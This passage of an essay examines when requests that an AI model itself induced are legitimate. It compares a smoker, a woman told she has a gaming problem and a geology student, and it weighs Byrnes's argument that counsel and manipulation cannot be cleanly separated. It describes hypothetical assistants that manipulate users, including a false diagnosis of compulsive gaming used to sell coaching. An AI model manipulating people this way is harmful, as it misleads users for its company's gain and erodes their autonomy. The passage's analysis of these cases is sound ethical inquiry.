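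A 2019 Cochrane review of 37 studies with more than 15,000 participants found too little evidence to say whether motivational interviewing helps people quit smoking. Mahmood and colleagues (2025) at the University of Toronto tested a chatbot that uses a language model to conduct this kind of interview. Among 106 smokers, average confidence in being able to quit rose by 1.7 points on a scale from 0 to 10 between the start of the conversation and a week later. In an automated check, 98% of the chatbot's remarks followed the method's standards.

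The trial had no comparison group, and people who feel more able to quit don't necessarily want to quit more. But the designers openly aimed to move smokers toward a decision to quit. If a participant then asked an assistant for help with their craving, that would be an induced request, but few people would object to the assistant helping.

### Five tests and three people

A rule against acting on any induced request would therefore be too strict. To find a better rule, we can compare the woman with the farming game to two other people who also acquire a wish because of somebody else.

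In one case, a 50-year-old smoker is unsure whether to quit. He tried once, six years ago. An assistant interviews him as the Toronto chatbot would, and after twenty minutes he asks it to help him want cigarettes less. In the other, a 17-year-old student takes geology only because it fits her timetable. Her teacher loves the subject, and by spring she wishes she were eager to get up at five to look at a cliff, although she would still rather stay in bed.

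| | Undecided smoker | Woman told she has a problem | Student with a good teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the wish exist without the influence? | Not yet, at least | No | No |
| Did anyone aim at it? | Yes, openly | Perhaps not | Yes, in a general way |
| Who gains? | Mostly him | Mostly the company | Mostly her |
| Had the person voiced it before? | In part | No | No |
| Does it survive disclosure and time away? | Probably | Doubtful | Probably |

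We can't tell these cases apart by asking whether the wish would exist without the influence. By that test, most education would also be illegitimate, since good teachers often leave students with wishes they wouldn't otherwise have had.

The test of *whether anyone aimed at the wish* gives nearly the wrong answer, because the counselor and the teacher both aim at the change, while the woman's wish may be a by-product of a careless question and a subscription target. The test works better if "aiming" includes anything that the assistant's training or its company's business rewards. Even then it wrongly counts against the teacher, so it is more useful as a reason to look closely than as a verdict.

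*Who gains* is a better guide, and is relatively easy to check. It fits all three cases, but not every other one. Someone can gain from a change that is good for the person, as the teacher does by earning a salary, or a company does by selling a stop-smoking program to smokers who are right to buy it. An assistant could also talk someone into a pointless wish that benefits nobody, as when it nags the man about mushrooms. Gain is most worrying when it depends on the wish and not on whether the person ends up better off. If a company charges the woman for every month she feels she has a problem, it profits from her never getting over it.

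Another test is *whether the person had voiced the wish before*. An assistant that keeps records can check this easily. The smoker passes because he tried to quit long before he used the assistant. The student fails, but so would anyone who had just learned something new about themselves, as Ellie House did after Netflix's recommendations. An earlier wish is good evidence that a request isn't induced, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it is.

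The best way to separate the cases is to check whether the wish survives disclosure and time away, a test that closely follows Christman's conditions. Telling the woman how her wish arose lets her pay attention to the process and decide whether she would have resisted it. Time away from the assistant removes an influence that might be keeping her from thinking clearly. *Beyond History* takes up Mele's argument that full autonomy depends not only on an attitude's history but also on how a person goes on holding it and how it affects what she does. So a wish with a bad beginning could become properly hers if she keeps it after learning where it came from. A wish could also stop being hers, even if it began well, if only a daily message keeps it going.

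The disclosure would have to be specific, because she would learn nothing from "AI can influence your opinions." The assistant could say that she hadn't mentioned wanting to play less until it asked, that playing for longer than she intended isn't a disorder, and that the company sells the coaching plan it recommended. Time away should mean a couple of weeks in which the assistant doesn't raise the subject, even if she uses the assistant for other things. If it remembers past conversations, it should also drop the label, or every new conversation will start from the assumption that she has a problem. She could also describe her evenings to a friend and see whether the friend is worried.

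The test can still fail. Beth would pass it, since she would read a full account of the brainwashing and be grateful to the dean. The test works only if the influence is weak enough for the person to reconsider it. That is probably true of most of what an assistant does in a few weeks, but may not be true of a year of nightly conversations. The question of who gains should carry more weight as the influence gets longer and more intimate, because the answer doesn't depend on what the person has come to think.

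### Is there a line to draw?

Perhaps these tests have exceptions because nothing definite separates good influence from bad. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes (2026) argues that there may be no principled distinction between counsel and manipulation, or at least none that helps build safe AI. Byrnes is writing about future AI that works somewhat like a human brain, and explicitly sets aside language models, but the argument is about people's desires, so it applies to assistants too.

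Byrnes notes that if Bob lies to you about what a button does and you press it, people ordinarily trace the action to Bob's will instead of yours. This treats a person's will as if it had no causes. But every desire has causes, and an empty stomach makes you want lunch even when nobody is manipulating you. The better an AI can predict how people respond to what it says, the less sense it makes to ask whether a choice came from them or from their circumstances. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, some philosophers draw a stronger conclusion from similar premises. They hold that nobody governs themselves if outside causes fully determine their motives, and that mind control only makes this obvious.

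People also choose their words according to whether they approve, calling a conversation "counsel" if it turned out well and a similar one "manipulation" if it turned out badly. Byrnes notes that people who become skilled at influencing others tend to use the skill freely and describe it in flattering terms, which is why Dale Carnegie's book is called *How to Win Friends and Influence People*. An AI that wanted to avoid manipulating anyone might excuse its own influence in the same way.

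Byrnes then considers ways to define the difference more precisely, and several resemble the tests above.

- An AI could avoid moving people away from what they would want if it did nothing. But telling someone a plain fact can change what they want.
- An AI could inform people while having no stake in what they end up wanting. But Byrnes thinks a good teacher has to care whether students understand, and what people believe affects what they want.
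- An AI could rely on people's own judgment of which influences are good. But an AI that gradually changes what people think is good can change that judgment too.

One good reply, which Max Harms suggested as a stopgap, is to distinguish what people want for its own sake from what they want as a means. If an assistant tells you the shop is closed, it changes your plan to go there, which is fine. If it tells you harrowing stories about pigs until you care more about them, it changes something you want for its own sake. The distinction shows which influences an assistant should be most careful with, though it doesn't settle whether you should care more about pigs. A second-order desire can be of either kind. The smoker may want to lose his craving only because he wants to live longer, whereas the student wants to become someone who loves geology.

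Another reply to Byrnes is that deception, at least, is easy to define without mentioning free will. An assistant manipulates someone if it gives her false beliefs and she then acts on them in ways that serve its aims instead of hers. This definition covers the false diagnosis of compulsive gaming, but not an assistant that truthfully reminds her every evening how many hours she has played this year.

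One respondent to the essay says that some cases are clear and that consent can turn manipulation into something like therapy or coaching. Another answers that many clients later feel their therapist manipulated them. On this view, someone who hires a coach is predicting that she will be glad of the changes, and she may be wrong. Consent is an even weaker defense when the assistant induced the request, because the assistant helped to produce the consent. It would help if the person agreed to the influence beforehand, like a smoker who joins a program after being told that it will try to make him want to quit.

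Another suggestion is to let people set the standard themselves. A user could tell her assistant not to influence her in ways she would call manipulative, and to report doubtful cases so she can decide. But a clever enough system could find ways of changing her that don't look like manipulation at the time, though they would have appalled her if she had seen the whole plan in advance. This is a serious worry about AI much better at persuasion than any human. The user's own standard would probably work quite well for an assistant that asks clumsy questions about a farming game.

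So Byrnes may be right that no definition will cover every case, but people often manage without one. English courts, for example, can judge whether a gift was made freely without a theory of free will. If an elderly man gives most of his savings to an adviser he relies on, and ordinary motives don't explain the gift, a court can presume undue influence. The adviser then has to show that the man gave the money freely, for instance by proving that the man had independent advice.

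Developers could treat requests similarly. If the assistant suggested that something was wrong before the person ever mentioned it, and the company stands to gain, the assistant should presume that the request is induced. It would then wait to help until the woman has heard how the idea arose, spent a couple of weeks without hearing more about it, and ideally talked to somebody else. If she still wants to stop playing, it can help her. The man with the mushrooms needs much less protection. The assistant can admit that it has been bringing up mushrooms for weeks, and ask whether he wants to try some or would rather it dropped the subject.
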